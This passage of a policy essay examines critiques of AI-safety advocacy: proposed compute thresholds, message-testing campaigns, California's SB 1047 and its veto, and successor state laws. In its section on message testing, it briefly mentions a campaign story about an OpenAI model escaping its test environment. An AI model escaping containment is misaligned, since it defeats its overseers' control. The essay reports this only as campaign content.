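ICFG's higher threshold would also have covered an open model. In July 2024, Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, nearly four times ICFG's limit.

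The groups Weiss-Blatt picked out were not unusual. The same post by 1a3orn names others with similar or stricter ideas, including the campaign group PauseAI, which wanted to require approval for training runs above a size such as 1 billion parameters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, however, Scott Alexander says that most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open models, and that the few whose policies would rule them out treat this as collateral damage. He may well be right about their motives, but the effect on people who build on open models is the same either way.

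### Thresholds that soon looked low

Weiss-Blatt argues that these limits were ridiculous when the groups proposed them and look even more so now. She quotes the venture capitalist Rohit Krishnan: "It's always just a bit higher than where we are today." Llama 2 is a good example for her argument. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, called for the government to stop the model's release. According to 1a3orn, he thought it was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. Far stronger open models have since become ordinary business tools.

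The usual reply is that the thresholds were meant to be revised, but the CAIS and CAIP proposals mainly provide for making them stricter. CAIS wrote that its threshold "would be updated over time" to account for better algorithms, which let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so the number would have had to fall. CAIP's bill would have the agency review its thresholds every year and correct any that proved inadequate. Mowshowitz objected that the agency should equally have to drop those that proved unnecessary. He also thought 10²⁴ FLOP was too low to begin with.

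The groups later supported higher thresholds. By 2024, CAIS's lobbying arm was backing California's SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the earlier figure. Critics of the movement will see this change as confirmation of Krishnan's joke, and supporters will see it as the correction of a mistake.

The harm from a wrong compute threshold depends on what the threshold triggers. If developers above it must run some tests and file a report, setting it too low wastes a little money. If they may not release the model at all, researchers and small companies would have lost several years of useful work. Weiss-Blatt's objection is therefore strong against the proposals from ICFG and CAIS and fairly weak against FLI's. It also doesn't show that a much more capable open model would be safe, since compute is only a proxy for capability.

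### Testing the messages

Weiss-Blatt connects these proposals to a public campaign in two newsletter articles called "The AI Panic Campaign", which Ben's Bites summarises in *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*. She says two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, surveyed the public to learn which wordings best convince people that AI could cause extinction. Her later Techdirt article adds that such groups compare reactions by party, age, gender, education, occupation and place of residence. The phrase "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" worked better with Democrats.

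The Campaign for AI Safety was open about all of this. In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, its organiser, Nik, announced that he was testing messages for a handbook on how to communicate extinction risk and call for a moratorium on more capable AI, and he invited readers to contribute their own. He was also testing billboards and running a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. The campaign's account held $2,073.24, so it is odd that the group is near the centre of a story about a $1.6 billion operation.

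Later and larger studies mostly found that messages about extinction work poorly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced lasting public action. Concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. One co-author works at the Centre for Future Generations, apparently ICFG under a new name, so at least one group on Weiss-Blatt's list of proposals has also tested messages.

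The British study that Weiss-Blatt wrote about in 2026 appears to be a trial by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports its results. In March 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

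The most recent evidence suggests that campaigners may not need separate messages for men and women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups in July and August in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. One story worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and raised catastrophe only at the end.

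Andrew Ng (2026), a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, credits Weiss-Blatt's newsletter in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* for pointing him to a large British study, almost certainly the Social Change Lab trial. Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he worries about organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He proposes to judge campaigners partly by whether their position stays consistent or shifts to whichever concern sways people.

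The trial's purpose gives him some support. In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could "use immediately", and offered to advise at least two advocacy groups. None of the recent funders it named is among the four main sources in Weiss-Blatt's first count.

Every campaign tests its messages, and finding clear words for a real worry is not deceptive. People can worry about both jobs and extinction. The AI industry's ads attacking Alex Bores over Palantir are a plainer case of arguing about one thing because of another. But Ng's test does apply to the LessWrong post, whose writer argues that "narrow harms open wide doors" and hopes that parents who start out worried about chatbots will come to understand the larger danger. Weiss-Blatt describes a similar method in her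 article on malaria nets, though the LessWrong writer recommends it openly and believes that the narrow harms are real too.

Warnings about extinction may persuade politicians more easily than they persuade the public. According to the same post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used such warnings to get more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

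### Who else wanted licences, and who paid

The best-known call for licensing came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of ability. Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing, and that September he and Josh Hawley published a framework that proposed licences for advanced models. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed it and quoted similar praise from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

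Companies may have supported licensing for selfish reasons, since a licence costs a large firm little and can keep small rivals out. Ng accuses big AI companies of talking up AI's dangers to block competition from open models. Weiss-Blatt could also point out that OpenAI had taken money from Open Philanthropy. But Microsoft and two senators from opposite parties did not need EA donors to interest them in licensing.

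Gladstone's government contract counts against the donor theory. But the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) says that the center's bill corresponds to one part of Gladstone's plan and that the center was "proud to be working alongside" the firm. The two proposals were therefore not independent, and Weiss-Blatt has reason to treat them as parts of one effort, even though their funding came from different sources.

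CAIP did begin with money from donors on Weiss-Blatt's list. Its launch announcement credited private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant programme whose main backer was Jaan Tallinn. In April 2025, CAIP published a revised bill with independent checks on developers and security rules for hardware (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Soon afterwards, Green-Lowe appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that the group had been "unable to get funding from traditional donors" and would have to close within 30 days. It closed, partly because of hiring mistakes and partly because funders preferred research to lobbying.

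"Traditional donors" probably includes Open Philanthropy, but the phrase does not prove that Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down. The group with the most detailed licensing bill in Washington still ran out of money while the donors who supposedly wanted such a bill had plenty. They may have disliked the bill, doubted the staff or preferred to work through fellows and think tanks. Weiss-Blatt's account depends on the last explanation, and even that suggests the donors were more cautious than the proposals she quotes.

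In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced AI models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The center frequently opposes the administration, so its label deserves some caution. If the center is right, the administration brought AI licensing to the United States less than a year after its own AI adviser denounced the "Doomer Industrial Complex."

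## California's SB 1047 and its sponsor, the Center for AI Safety

SB 1047 got much further than any of those six proposals. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Weiss-Blatt calls it one of two "cautionary tales" about AI panic, the other being the European Union's AI Act. Her critique is also better supported here than in Washington, because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Open Philanthropy funded, openly helped write the bill.

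### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computation costing more than $100 million. It also covered developers who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. According to a podcast by 80,000 Hours, no model at the time met these thresholds. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model used less than 40% of the computation required.

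The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI acting with little human supervision. It also included other harms of similar gravity. A developer had to do the following:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan, with sensitive parts blacked out.
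2. Before release, test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to build in safeguards.
3. Hold the model back if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would have barred companies from punishing employees who reported dangers, and it would have required cloud providers to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

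The penalties were civil. If a violation caused injury, damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, the maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also sue for damages and ask a court for an order against the developer.

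The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a 48 to 16 Assembly vote on 28 August. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten gives slightly incorrect counts for the last two votes, 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine while the bill became milder.

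### What the August amendments removed

Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm, so he had a motive to make the bill sound moderate, but the final text bears him out on the main points:

- Developers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Calvin says this left no new criminal liability in the bill.
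- The bill no longer created a Frontier Model Division to regulate developers. An existing agency took over its main tasks, under a nine-member board.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance".
- The state could fine developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure.

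Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that California's budget deficit was another reason to drop the new regulator. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article appeared four months later and does not mention the amendments.

### The three sponsors

In California, a bill's "author" is a legislator, and its "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes or backs the bill and helps to draft and promote it. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His office named the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California as the bill's three sponsors. Encode Justice is a youth group that campaigns on AI. Economic Security California belongs to a progressive network with no particular tie to EA. Astral Codex Ten credits that network with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups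 that the bill also proposed.

*The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a hostile article in the newsletter From the New World, claims that CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name". Calvin says that Wiener had already published a bill stating his intentions and went looking for organisations to help turn it into detailed law, and that the sponsors then put "technical meat on the bones" while Wiener stayed "very deeply in the details". The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. CAIS's influence on the text is much better documented than any Horizon fellow's influence on a federal bill.

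The grants are harder to connect to the bill. From the New World puts Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at nearly $10 million by the time Wiener turned to it. That is a little over 1% of the Open Philanthropy total in Weiss-Blatt's count, and we cannot tell from that figure what share of CAIS's budget the grants covered or who paid for the Action Fund. Calvin told the newsletter's writer, or someone the writer quotes, that CAIS set up the Action Fund after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers", including Wiener. If so, Wiener was interested before the lobbying arm existed. Alexander, who relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, writes that Wiener had attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco and that Alexander's own ex-girlfriend had explained AI risk to the senator. It seems that the movement reached Wiener through the city's social life and that the grants paid for the expertise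 he then needed.

Critics also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, because he held a stake in Gray Swan, a security start-up that tests AI models. A law requiring annual audits could have brought such a firm customers. Hendrycks gave up his shares, which Alexander values at about $20 million. Alexander blames "trolls" for the accusation. That seems unfair to the critics, because someone who helps to write an audit requirement should not own part of a company that might profit from it. But few people motivated by money would have given up that much equity.

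### Liability, drafting and trade-offs

Weiss-Blatt objects to the bill's "strict developer liability provisions". In law, "strict liability" makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. SB 1047 instead required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Calvin said some people in AI safety wanted strict liability or licensing, and that the bill had neither. Weiss-Blatt may only have meant that the provisions were severe, which is a matter of opinion.

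Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* complains more specifically that developers would be held responsible for crimes that other people committed with their models. The final text limited this responsibility by requiring that the model cause or "materially enable" the harm, and by excluding information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

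The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had just finished two years at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. He wrote *In Support of SB 1047*, arguing that people who think current AI can't do serious harm should not mind liability, since it costs little unless such harm occurs. A commenter called Neil replied that developers would have to write safety plans whether or not anything went wrong. He also predicted that they would all copy one another's plans, because a court would judge each company against its peers, and that any flaw would then be shared by all of them. The bill's text does make that comparison relevant to whether a developer took reasonable care, so his worry was serious.

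Her charge that such bills are "vaguely written" is partly right. Nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for a technology with almost no case law, and "other grave harms" left room for argument. The California Legislature also seems to have passed a drafting error. The bill's definition of a modified copy included versions fine-tuned below the compute limit at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million, but supporters said the original developer would be responsible for modifications that cost less than that. Read literally, the definition left out the cheap fine-tuning that Aaronson considered the main danger.

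Her claim that these bills "don't consider tradeoffs" is harder to defend. Judging whether a risk is "unreasonable" means weighing it against something else, and the August amendments weakened enforcement to lower costs to developers. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. There was little evidence, however, that the bill's threshold was the right one. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat whom From the New World quotes, called the thresholds arbitrary and the evidence for the bill thin.

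### Start-ups and open models

Few start-ups spend $100 million to train a single model, so the direct burden on them would have been small. One of Aaronson's commenters thought a big company could still use the law to drain a smaller rival's funds by making it pay lawyers to prove that its model was exempt. That could happen to a firm near the threshold, but a firm that spent a few million dollars on training would have had little trouble proving its exemption.

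The indirect burden is a better argument, because many start-ups build on open models that larger companies release and would suffer if those companies stopped releasing them. The bill's shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control, so the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li was wrong to argue in Fortune that it would destroy open-source AI. But the developer also had to consider what other people might do to the model after its release. Nick Moran, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, noted that this included combining it with other software, with no limit on how much those people spent. He could not see how anyone could test for that, and concluded that the bill "effectively outlaws releasing the weights of a covered model".

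Aaronson did not really deny it for the most dangerous models. He gave the example of a model that could help an ordinary person start a pandemic. If the developer trains it to refuse and then publishes the weights, someone else can remove the refusals with a day of computing. If fear of liability stops the developer from publishing, he wrote, "that's not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect". Moran's conclusion goes too far for models that stay safe after such changes, since the bill required reasonable care, not certainty. But Weiss-Blatt is right that the bill would have made releasing the largest open models riskier, and its defenders thought that was sometimes a good thing.

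### Supporters and opponents

From the New World wrongly claims that almost everyone relevant outside EA opposed the bill. Supporters included the Latino Community Foundation, the AI start-ups Imbue and Notion, and SEIU, one of the largest American unions. Elon Musk also backed it, although it would have regulated his company xAI, which Hendrycks advised.

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also supported the bill, mainly out of concern about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. The policy writer Dean Ball complained that some of the actors whom Encode Justice recruited did not even believe in catastrophic risk. The actors' support counts against the idea that EA donors manufactured all the backing for the bill, but it also means that some supporters wanted the bill for reasons that had little to do with its contents. KQED quotes Calvin saying that people could support it without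 finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, because hackers and makers of biological weapons were reason enough.

Alexander reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. The poll is weak evidence of public demand, because most people had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the pollster called. But the result makes it hard to argue that donors imposed the bill on an unwilling state.

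Weiss-Blatt describes the opposition as a coalition of academics and "little tech". She leaves out Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, all of which had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in Li's start-up. Commercial interests do not make an objection false, but an account that examines the financial interests of the bill's supporters should also examine those of its opponents.

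### The veto

Weiss-Blatt writes that Newsom vetoed the bill because of a need for "evidence-based, workable regulation". She is right about the "evidence-based" part, since Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, insisted that any rules rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of where people used it.

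But Newsom made another complaint that Weiss-Blatt leaves out. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is close to the opposite of her view that the bill went too far. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", so his veto hardly endorsed the idea that doomers had invented the danger.

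On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dismisses Newsom's veto message as insincere, because nobody in the debate had wanted to regulate small models more strictly. He suspects that Newsom was returning a favor to wealthy supporters such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign and apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander was on the losing side, and he has no direct evidence for this. He also mocked the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto, but he turned out to be wrong about it.

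### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Li helped lead that expert group, which reported in June 2025 and recommended more openness from AI companies. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its report. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7, and Newsom signed it about a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
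| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Money threshold | Over $100 million in training cost | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the full duties |
| Safety plan | Develop, follow and publish | Develop, follow and publish |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed after a published report |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
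| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute but dropped the parts Weiss-Blatt disliked most. A company pays a fine if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own safety plan, so the law mainly enforces honesty about safety.

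The sponsors this time were Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, but not CAIS. Groups from the movement still backed the bill, though. The official list of supporters includes the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, along with the state's labour federation and the California Democratic Party. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reported.

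New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whom the industry's campaign committee later tried to keep out of Congress. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would make it easier for Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the New York bill. She signed it that December. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, gave parents much of the credit. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that from January 2027 developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

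Illinois adopted another part of the vetoed bill. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

None of these laws is a licensing regime, and neither was SB 1047. New York has opened a register for large developers, but they don't need the state's permission to train or release a model. SB 1047 came closest to licensing because it would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. But the developer would have judged that risk first, and the state would have had to go to court to challenge the judgement.

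Weiss-Blatt's April 2026 Techdirt article was about a documentary, not these laws, so one has to apply her earlier objections to them. Most of them don't fit well. SB 53 has no release ban and no penalty tied to the harm a model causes, so her remaining objections would be to the paperwork and to who some of the supporters are.

### Did the panic peak in 2024?

In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt wrote on Techdirt that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down". She also described a pattern in which doomers frighten people, the fear helps the doomers get strict rules, and those who listened regret it.

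Her European example fits the pattern fairly well, but California doesn't. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the EU's AI Act, admitted that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high". In California, Wiener listened to the warnings and came back with another bill, and Newsom, who had vetoed the first, signed the second and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

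Weiss-Blatt's forecast was accurate for Washington in 2025, where the new administration promised to cut regulation of the industry. Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing AI rules for ten years, but Congress did not adopt his moratorium. She also correctly predicted an intense fight in the states, but did not foresee how much of it her opponents would win. By 2026, *Newsletter / Issue No. 63*, from the research group Aventine, was announcing that "AI Doomerism Has Gone Mainstream".

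Weiss-Blatt could reply that the backlash worked, since SB 53 passed only after Wiener had removed the release ban, the audits and the larger fines. That is a fair reading of 2025, but it fits less well in Illinois, where legislators restored the audits.
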